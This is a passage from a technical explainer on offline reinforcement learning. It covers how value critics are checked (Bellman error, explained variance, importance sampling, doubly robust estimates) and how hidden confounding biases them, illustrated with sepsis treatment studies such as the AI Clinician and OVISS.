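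Pessimism also has a theoretical defence. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved in 2021 that, with a suitable uncertainty penalty, the loss depends on how uncertain the estimates are along the best policy's path. The loss is small if the data cover that path well, even if they cover other actions poorly, but no method is guaranteed to find the path if the data leave it out. This result supports penalties that shrink as evidence accumulates, unlike the fixed c in the example, which keeps rejecting B.

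Low estimates cause another problem if the agent later starts collecting its own data. A mediocre new action with a realistic estimate can look better than a good action that CQL has undervalued, so performance may drop at first. Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by not pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the original data.

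A weaker constraint can also be enough with a normalised critic, as in Yue and colleagues' maze. Other researchers avoid the penalty by simulating long sequences of actions with a learned model, so the agent relies less on the critic.

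## How can a value estimate be checked?

The most convenient check on a critic is the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent its estimates are with one another. For a given state and action, it is the critic's estimate minus its average target, which equals the average temporal-difference error with the sign reversed. Computing it requires only recorded steps, not the true values.

### Low Bellman errors with wrong values

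A critic with low Bellman errors can still be badly wrong, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so they cancel out of the calculation and leave only the errors:

Bellman error = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

The value error is the estimate minus the true value. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 everywhere. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, and every step has only one possible outcome, the Bellman error has a size of 0.01 or 1.99 with equal probability. Its average size is therefore 1 in both cases, although the value errors are 100 times as large in the first.

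Missing data can hide errors of any size. If the data contain no step out of some state, the critic can give that state any value and make the estimates for earlier states agree with it. This happened in the corridor, where a wrong estimate for C produced no temporal-difference errors at A or B.

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for the same problem on five simulated robots. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which repeatedly fits the critic to one-step targets computed from an earlier copy of itself. Both had to estimate the values of a fully trained policy from data that a noisier version of it had produced. At noise level 0.5, for example, half the actions were completely random and the rest were disturbed. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a share of the average true value:

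| Robot and noise level | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 46 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 138 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

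Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) had the higher Bellman error but the more accurate value estimates on every noisy dataset. Random transitions can bias full-gradient methods, but the simulator and the evaluated policy were deterministic, so that bias cannot explain the result.

The Bellman error is more useful for comparing critics trained by the same method on on-policy data, where Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the value error. A large Bellman error also proves that some estimate is wrong by at least about half as much. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends testing linear critics by fitting one to data from a random policy and checking whether its Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate, but a critic that passes may still have the wrong values.

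### Comparison with Monte Carlo values

Anyone who can rerun the task from a chosen state can compare the critic's estimate with a Monte Carlo value, which is the average outcome of many runs from that state. If each run ends in success (1) or failure (0), the average of 256 runs has a standard error of at most 0.031. This is precise enough to show that an estimate of 0.8 is wrong for a state whose true value is 0.5, but not to rank two actions with true values of 0.50 and 0.52, because the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.044.

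A cheaper check uses one return per state but many states. Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts those returns:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Here G is the observed return, V is the critic's estimate, and Var is the variance across the sample. Perfect predictions score 1, and a critic that gives every state the same value scores 0. A negative score means the critic predicts worse than a constant would.

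Explained variance cannot detect a constant bias, because adding 100 to every estimate leaves it unchanged. It can also be low for accurate estimates when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and half the states lead to success 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The true values then have a variance of 0.01 and the returns a variance of 0.25, so even a perfect critic has an explained variance of only 0.04.

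The sign of the score is easier to interpret. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. Its training method uses the critic only while the score is positive and otherwise compares each return with the batch average. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent trained this way succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 31% for a standard method that always used the critic and 16% for one that never did.

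The proof assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to random variation in the returns. A critic that has memorised those returns violates this assumption and scores too high, so the test should use data the critic was not trained on. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a critic trained on 1,280 records of retail customer service scored 0.41 on held-out retail records and 0.28 on records from airlines, a setting it was not trained on.

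### Ranking two actions

A critic can predict returns well and still rank actions wrongly, because most of the variation in returns may be between states rather than between actions in the same state. Suppose the two actions in an easy state are worth 0.91 and 0.89, and those in a hard state 0.11 and 0.09. A critic that swaps the two values within each state ranks the worse action higher in both states, even though each estimate is off by only 0.02 and the estimates explain 99.8% of the variance in the true values.

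Pairwise ordering accuracy measures this fault directly. It is the share of action pairs in the same state that the critic ranks in the same order as their Monte Carlo values. Random guessing scores 50%, and the critic in the example scores 0%.

*VinePPO* (2024) reports a similar gap in critics for language models that solve mathematics problems. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and measured the value of each with 256 runs. For most of training, the largest model's critic picked the best step only slightly more often than chance.

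Ranking is harder when the outcome is further away. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested critics for language-model agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Explained variance and ordering accuracy both fell as the number of remaining steps grew, and ordering accuracy approached chance for the decisions furthest from the outcome.

Errors in the Monte Carlo values can make a critic look less accurate than it is. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a critic ordered only 57% of 195 action pairs correctly on household tasks. But they estimated each action's value from just three runs. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. When three runs of each give different averages, the better action has the higher average only about 75% of the time, so even a perfect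 critic would score about 75% on such pairs.

The critic was also more accurate when the gap between its two estimates was larger. Its accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% for the quarter with the largest. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had succeeded in all three runs and the other in none. The agent's success rate was 70% when it chose the one of four proposed actions that led to the state with the highest estimated value, compared with 57% when it chose by majority vote. A critic with low average accuracy can still be useful if it ranks actions correctly in the important choices.

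Ordering accuracy also depends on which pairs the test includes. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary critic compared pairs of partial solutions near the end of the solutions, and in 78% of pairs it rated the one from a successful attempt above the one from an unsuccessful attempt. But when it had to pick the best of several partial solutions at the same stage of the same problem, it scored about 15% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

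Simple rules can also order more than 50% of pairs correctly. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a critic could determine how many planned actions an agent should carry out before planning again. On one puzzle task, the critic ordered 91% of pairs of action sequences correctly, but always preferring the longer sequence would have ordered 74% correctly.

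Testing a value estimate only on recorded actions can miss errors that appear when a search picks the highest-scoring action. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) tested several critics on a small problem with known values, where the agent took whichever candidate action scored highest. With the contrastive critics, which learn by telling matching examples from mismatched ones, the chosen action's score rose as the number of candidates grew, while its true value fell. Many candidates lay outside the range of actions in the training data. The agent kept choosing good actions when it used a critic trained on Bellman targets.

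### Importance sampling

An evaluator can't treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point, so they have to estimate the value of one policy (the target policy) from records that another policy (the behaviour policy) produced. Importance sampling does this by multiplying the return of each recorded run by a weight. At each step, the importance ratio is the target policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it, and the weight is the product of these ratios over the whole run. The weighted returns are correct on average if the evaluator knows these probabilities and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take.

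If the target policy takes each logged action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, the importance weight after 20 steps is 2^20, or about one million. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a task that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks actions at random, and the target policy always picks the first. Suppose each run lasts 20 steps and the target policy's return is 1. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that none follows the target policy throughout, which makes the estimate 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is about 105. Yet the records contain about 100,000 uses of the first action, more than enough to learn its reward.

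Two refinements reduce the noise but don't eliminate it on long tasks. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect that reward. Weighted importance sampling divides the estimate by the average weight in the data, which introduces some bias but prevents a few large weights from inflating the result.

However, the largest possible weight can exaggerate the problem. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared two tasks with the same largest possible weight, about 3.5 billion. In both, the behaviour policy took a certain action 10% of the time. The target policy took that action 12.5% of the time over 100 steps in one task, and 90% of the time over 10 steps in the other. Errors were smaller in the long task, where the policies were similar. The average squared weight, which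 largely determines the noise, is about 2 in the long task and 1.2 billion in the short one. When the policies were similar and the task lasted only 10 steps, plain importance sampling had about a third of FQE's mean squared error.

On long tasks, importance sampling can fail even when only a small share of the actions are random. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) used simulated-robot data in which 90% of the actions came from the target policy and 10% were random. Importance sampling and its variants gave unreliable estimates because the products of ratios either vanished or became extremely variable. If each action's source is independent, the chance that a hundred actions in a row come from the target policy is about 0.003%.

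### Fitted and doubly robust estimates

FQE avoids these products by learning from single steps. For each recorded step, it computes a target from the reward and its current estimate for the action the target policy would take next. It fits a function to these targets, repeats the process with the new function, and then averages the estimates over the starting states. In the task with one state, it combines all 100,000 uses of the first action and gets the right answer.

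But FQE is itself a critic, so it can have the faults it is supposed to detect. If its family of functions cannot represent the true values, the estimate is biased, and the size of that bias is hard to determine from the data. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine a fitted estimate with importance sampling. Working backwards from the end of each recorded run, they compute

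D = V̂(s) + ρ (r + γD′ − Q̂(s, a))

V̂ and Q̂ are the fitted estimates for the target policy, ρ is the importance ratio for that step, and D′ is the result for the next step. The term in brackets corrects the fitted estimate by comparing it with what happened.

Suppose there is only one decision. The behaviour policy takes action A half the time, and the target policy always takes it. The reward for A is 1, but the fitted estimate is 0.8. Importance sampling counts each record of A as 2 and every other record as 0. The doubly robust method counts each record of A as 0.8 + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 and every other record as 0.8. Both methods average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 with importance sampling and 0.2 with the doubly robust method.

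The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the ratios or the fitted estimates are correct. It may still need far too much data on a long task. With a weight of one million, an error of 0.01 in Q̂ can change the result for a single run by about 10,000. Jiang and Li also show that if rewards or transitions are random, the variance can stay large even when the fitted estimates are exact.

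How accurate a value estimate must be depends on how the evaluator will use it. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) measures the values of ten policies by running them, then compares each method's estimates with those values in three ways: the size of the error, the agreement between the estimated and true rankings, and the return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. A method that overrates every policy by the same amount would fail only the first test.

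### When the data needed grow exponentially

No method can guarantee a good estimate from recorded data without strong assumptions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove this for undiscounted tasks of H steps. They assume that the true values of every policy are weighted sums of d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works well for a one-step task, but they construct longer tasks in which every method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value within a fixed error with 90% probability.

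With d = 8 and H = 20, the construction has four ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the data. One action in an ordinary state leads to the special state at the next step. The features make each special state worth twice as much as taking that action in an ordinary state at the same step, so the values double with every step back from the end.

In one version of the task, the special starting state is worth 1, and the recorded rewards on the last step average about one millionth. In the other version, the starting state is worth 0, and all rewards average 0. The recorded last-step rewards are always +1 or −1, in almost equal numbers, so telling the versions apart takes on the order of 4^20 samples, or about a trillion.

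This is a worst case, and FQE did much better on the simulated robots. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions, either of which makes far fewer samples enough. The first is that the features in the data closely match those the target policy will encounter. The second, called completeness, is that when any function in the family is used to estimate the next step's values, some function in the family also fits the resulting one-step targets. Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. He recommends estimating how well the data cover the target policy before deploying it. If coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range of possible values and waiting for more data.

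### Disagreement among critics

Two other warning signs can be checked without knowing the true values. One is steady growth in the estimates, which can precede divergence. The other is a difference between the estimates of several critics. Critics that start from different random weights tend to give different estimates where data are scarce, because few data points constrain how they extrapolate. The spread of their estimates can therefore serve as a measure of uncertainty.

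Critics trained on the same records can share errors, which the spread of their estimates does not show. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates then differ by only about 0.1, although each is typically off by about 1. Averaging a hundred critics reduces the independent part's standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the shared part unchanged.

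For this reason, Zou and colleagues, whose method uses disagreement to rank actions, add a fixed minimum to their measure of uncertainty. The minimum passed their tests with artificial noise, including noise common to both critics, but they chose the size of that noise themselves. Choosing a minimum that covers the shared errors of real critics would require knowing the true values. A variable missing from the records can also mislead all the critics in the same way, and it can bias importance sampling, FQE and doubly robust estimates.

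## What happens when the data came from someone who saw what the critic cannot?

A critic can learn that a helpful action is harmful, and more data only makes that wrong estimate more certain. This happens when a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the data, influenced both the recorded action and what followed. Medical records often have this problem because doctors choose treatments partly based on things nobody writes down.

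### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital wants to learn from its records whether to give a certain treatment. Half its patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can tell which are which, but the records don't include severity.

| Patients | Share the doctors treat | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
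| Mild | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Treatment raises survival by 0.2 in both groups. But nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, so survival among the treated is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.46. Nine in ten untreated patients are mild cases, so survival among the untreated is 0.74. A critic trained on these records estimates that treatment lowers survival by 0.28.

Treating everyone would actually give a survival rate of 0.70, and treating no one would give 0.50. The doctors achieve 0.60. An agent that follows the critic would treat no one. The estimated survival rate would be 0.74 but the actual rate would be 0.50, so the agent would do worse than the doctors whose records it learned from.

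With 100 records, a 95% confidence interval for the apparent effect runs from about −0.46 to −0.10. With 10,000 records, it narrows to between −0.30 and −0.26. Neither interval contains the true effect of +0.20, and the larger dataset makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

The usual checks don't catch this error. The critic predicts survival correctly in held-out records, and other critics trained on the same data would give the same estimates. Importance sampling also gives 0.46 for treating everyone if the evaluator estimates the doctors' treatment probabilities from the records. It would give the correct 0.70 if the evaluator knew how likely the doctors were to treat each patient, but those probabilities depend on severity, which is missing from the records. Penalising rare actions doesn't help, because the doctors treat exactly half of all patients, so the penalty is the same for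 both actions.

### Observing an action and choosing it

In a confounded decision process, a hidden variable u affects both the action a and the reward or the next state s′. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of bad weather. Bad weather also causes accidents, so if the records omit it, braking can look dangerous.

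The critic needs to know what happens when an agent chooses an action without regard to u. The standard notation for this is do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The observational and interventional transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(u | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, u)

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, a, u)

Both sums are over the possible values of u and differ only in their weights. In the hospital example, P(severe | treated) is 0.9 and P(severe) is 0.5. Weighting by the first gives a survival rate of 0.46 with treatment, and weighting by the second gives 0.70.

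The two probabilities are equal if, for a given recorded state, u has no influence on the action or no influence on what follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that an evaluator can read an off-policy estimate as the effect of adopting the new policy only under an assumption called sequential exchangeability. The hospital's records violate this assumption, which requires that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how each patient would fare under each treatment.

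According to the survey, many reinforcement learning researchers could ignore this problem because they usually had a simulator and let the agent generate its own data. An agent can't base its choices on a variable it has no access to, so the data it generates has no hidden confounder of this kind. Economists mostly work with records of other people's choices and have worried about the problem for much longer.

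### How the bias spreads across steps

A critic trained on confounded data solves the Bellman equation with the wrong transition probabilities. Its errors then travel backwards like any others. Suppose patients must survive three crises, each of which is severe or mild with equal chance, regardless of the earlier ones. The numbers for each crisis are the same as before, and the return is 1 if the patient survives all three. Without discounting, each backup multiplies the next value by the chance of surviving the current crisis:

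| Crises left | Critic's value for never treating | True value for never treating | True value for always treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The critic's value for never treating is 1.5 times too high with one crisis left and 3.2 times too high with three. Its value for always treating falls to 0.46³, or about 0.10, less than a third of the true value.

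Hidden variables can also bias the critic's learned rewards. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.74 at every step of an endless task and the true average is 0.50, its value estimate is 24 too high at γ = 0.99.

Removing bootstrapping doesn't correct this error, though it can fix divergence. Of the patients whom the doctors left untreated in all three crises, 41% survived, so a Monte Carlo average over their records gives the same wrong value. The temporal-difference errors also average zero, because the estimates are consistent with the recorded transitions.

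### Missing information without confounding

An agent that doesn't know how severe each patient's illness is can still learn correctly whether treatment helps or harms. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whom to treat and records who survives. Half the patients in each group are severe cases, so it finds survival rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.50 without, both of which are correct for the average patient.

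The missing information can still limit what the agent achieves. If treatment lowered survival in mild cases from 0.8 to 0.7, overall survival would be 0.55 if everyone were treated and 0.60 if only severe cases were. The agent correctly estimates 0.55 for treating everyone, but it cannot treat only severe cases because it can't tell them from mild ones.

Under partial observation, the agent's inputs don't fully determine the state, and a critic that bootstraps from states that look the same can learn wrong values. Suppose state A always leads to X, which is worth 1, and state B always leads to Y, which is worth 0. If X and Y look identical and occur equally often, a critic without memory gives both a value of 0.5. Bootstrapping then gives A and B 0.5 as well, although their true values are 1 and 0. Monte Carlo returns would give the right values for A and B, and so would a critic that remembered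 which state came before X or Y.

Memory corrects confounding only if the recorded history reveals what the doctors knew. For example, a patient's earlier blood pressure might indicate how severe the illness was.

### When the actor remembers more than the critic

A similar gap can arise inside a single agent. Engineers often train robots in simulation, where the exact state is available, but the finished robot will have only its sensors. In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the critic receives the simulator's state while the actor receives the history of observations and actions. The simulator's state is exact, but it doesn't include what the actor has learned from that history so far.

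Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that a critic given only the state is generally biased when the actor acts on its history. One of their tasks has a good exit and a bad exit, and the colour of a beacon shows which is which. The agent has to look at the beacon and remember the colour.

A simplified version shows the bias. The good exit is worth 1 and the bad one 0. On half of its visits to a junction, the agent has already seen the beacon and always chooses correctly, for a return of 1. On the other half it hasn't, so it guesses and averages 0.5. The simulator's state at the junction is the same in both cases, so the critic estimates 0.75 for each.

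If a trip to the beacon and back carries a penalty of 0.1, a critic with these estimates puts the agent's value at 0.75 before the trip and only 0.65 after it, with the penalty included. The actor therefore learns to skip the beacon, even though the trip raises its expected return from 0.5 to 0.9.

Baisero and Amato also show that the value of a state may not be well defined, because it depends on the mixture of histories that could have led to that state, and this mixture can change with the time elapsed. The critic's target may then keep shifting between batches of data, even if training uses Monte Carlo returns. Baisero and Amato expect the damage to vary with how much information the agent must gather and remember.

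An earlier robot-learning method used such a critic successfully, but its camera images showed almost the entire workspace, so the actor had little to remember. A critic that receives both the history and the state avoids the bias, because the average of its values over the states possible given a history equals the value of that history. In Baisero and Amato's experiments, this method learned better policies or learned faster than methods whose critic received only the state or only the history.

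### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment is a much-studied case of learning from experts' records. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by constricting blood vessels), but they disagree about the best doses and timing.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks with 48 variables and grouped the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and used dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest value. The return was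 +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

The researchers built 500 versions with different groupings and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, using a form of importance sampling. The AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Without discounting, these values would correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large improvement would be remarkable. According to Komorowski and colleagues, all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce deaths.

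They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given about the dose the AI Clinician recommended. That result is weak evidence, because a harmful policy can produce it too. In the hospital example, the critic recommends treating no one. Patients whose doctors agreed with the critic by not treating them survived 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Yet treating no one would lower overall survival from 60% to 50%.

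### Why giving no drugs scored well

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues had included a policy that never gives either drug. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation method was faulty.

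Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained the score in a reply the same year, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). If the policy under study gives no drug, importance sampling assigns zero weight to any patient who received one. The estimate for the no-drug policy therefore came only from the healthiest patients.

This can happen even when the records include severity. Suppose doctors treat every critical patient and no stable one. Critical patients survive 40% of the time with treatment and 20% without it, while untreated stable patients survive 80% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the doctors' survival rate is 0.60. The records contain no untreated critical patients, so weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy on stable patients alone and estimates its value as 0.80, when the true value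 is 0.50.

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way. If it disagrees with the doctors about the hardest cases, those patients' deaths lower the doctors' score but hardly affect its own. Komorowski and colleagues replied that an agent with a strong bias towards untreated, healthy patients would mostly recommend no drugs, but the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

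If doctors give more of a drug to sicker patients, confounding by severity makes the drug look harmful. This would not explain why the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. However, it also recommended less fluid than they gave, which is what this kind of confounding would produce.

The reply also reported a check on the transition table. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But this tests the observational transitions, not the interventional ones. In the hospital example, a model with survival rates of 0.46 and 0.74 correctly predicts 0.60 when doctors treat half the patients, but its predictions for treating everyone and for treating no one are both wrong.

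Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They showed one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model was different, the dataset was much smaller and the example was a single patient. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, probably because of external factors. If so, the patient's record omitted something that had guided the doctors' treatment.

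The AI Clinician's developers agreed that it was nowhere near ready for clinical use. They had limited it to actions that doctors took fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states its preferred action made up more than 5% of the doctors' choices. This limit keeps the agent close to the data, but value estimates for common actions can be confounded too.

### Variables lost in the grouping

A confounder can be in the hospital's database and still be missing from the critic's state. If one state groups severe and mild patients together, the critic cannot tell them apart, although the doctors could. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that such mixed states biased the learned policies towards inaction, as in the hospital example.

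That study reduced the problem by giving more weight to measurements that were strongly correlated with treatments and outcomes before grouping the patients. This helps only with variables that someone recorded. The study also trained a version to correct low blood pressure and similar problems quickly rather than to prevent deaths. That version's policies were closer to the doctors' treatment and to what guidelines recommend, but this agreement doesn't show that they would save more lives.

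### A hidden variable that favours treatment

Severity tends to make treatment look harmful, but other hidden variables can make it look better than it is. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, trained sepsis agents that could change treatment every hour. For patients near death, the agents consistently recommended vasopressors. The doctors had given vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours.

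Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures. The training data didn't include these decisions, so the difference between the agents and the doctors doesn't show that the doctors made mistakes.

Such decisions could mislead a critic. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the families of 10% of patients have decided to stop treatment. These patients don't get the drug, and they die. Half of the other patients get the drug, and their survival rate is 50% with or without it. Overall, survival is then 50% among patients who get the drug and 41% among those who don't, so the critic would learn that the drug saves lives even though it has no effect.

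The agents still preferred vasopressors when the researchers changed the learning algorithm and how they sampled the data, and when they required a set percentage of the critics to agree before giving the drug. These results rule out some quirks of a single training run, but all the critics learned from the same incomplete records.

Liao and colleagues warn that, without adequate correction, a policy learned from such records may copy the withdrawal of treatment and apply it to patients who could have recovered.

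### Timing errors

Another fault in sepsis data can look like confounding, although no variable is missing. When researchers divide records into fixed time blocks, they lose the order of events within each block. Jeter and colleagues raised this objection to the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks, because vasopressors act almost immediately.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for one hour, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The average over the four-hour block is about 69, above the recommended minimum of 65. In the critic's data, a patient with normal pressure received a vasopressor, because the state already includes the effect of the action that is supposed to follow it.

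Randomising the treatment would remove the confounding but not the timing error. If doctors tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient with a pressure of 50, the treated patients would have block averages of 69 and the untreated ones 50. The data would then include no record of a patient with low pressure receiving the drug. Building each state only from measurements taken before the action would fix the timing error, and it requires accurate times but no new variables.

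Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise between the available data and the need to capture rapid changes. Sun compared steps of different lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The results depended on how the agents were trained, but the best and most stable policies overall came from steps of one or two hours. Shorter steps are less likely to contain both an action and its effect, but they don't guarantee the right order.

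Grouping data into fixed blocks of time also removes the irregular timing of real decisions. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tested the effect of this in a simulated trial. Agents trained on evenly spaced data adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Standard evaluation on past records didn't detect this problem if those records had the same even spacing, so a good score could wrongly justify a clinical trial.

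### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, with the vasopressor norepinephrine first. They may later add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

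The study covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. The agent learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers then tested the rule on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply), organ function and norepinephrine dose.

In the outside hospitals, the learned rule differed from the doctors' practice mainly in how many patients would get vasopressin:

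| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's return was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

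The second method was a regression that compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it didn't. It gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition, to balance the recorded differences between the groups. Matching the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). The evidence about following the rule exactly therefore comes from a small part of the data.

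### How far hidden variables could explain the result

OVISS used hourly steps and recorded many measures of severity, so it is less exposed to the simplest form of confounding. But the data did not include the source of each infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also acknowledge that early vasopressin may reflect closer attention from staff, which could itself improve survival.

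They calculated that a hidden variable could explain away the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and dying, each by a factor of about 1.46. That is modest compared with the hospital example, where severity makes treatment nine times as likely and, among untreated patients, death four times as likely. The calculation doesn't show that such a variable exists in OVISS, and any real one would have to act in addition to the recorded measures of severity.

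The researchers also looked for effects that should not exist. Following the rule should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44), which is consistent with no effect, but the interval is too wide to rule out a spurious association as large as the main result.

Other checks weakened the finding. When the researchers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved from 0.81 to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. The results were also not significant with two-hour steps or equal weights for all parts of the reward. In the largest outside dataset, adding information about hospitals and intensive-care units to the analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

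In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. She thinks it does show that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes, in line with existing guidelines, but an observational study cannot establish that. An earlier randomised trial offers some support. Vasopressin appeared to help patients with less severe shock, though the difference between subgroups was not statistically significant.

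### Tests on new patients

OVISS did not test its rule on new patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. In May 2026, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues reviewed AI tools for sepsis in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* and found that most of the evidence for tools that personalise fluid treatment, including reinforcement learning, was still retrospective.

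Prospective studies have tested tools that help staff recognise and respond to sepsis. In one, five emergency departments combined automated monitoring with nurses and remote specialists, and the share of patients who received all the required early steps rose from 68% to 78%. The study didn't test a critic's estimates, because the system helped staff follow an existing protocol and didn't choose treatments by their predicted long-run value.

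*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios in an experiment on how the AI Clinician's dose recommendations affect what doctors prescribe. Such an experiment can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether following it would benefit patients.

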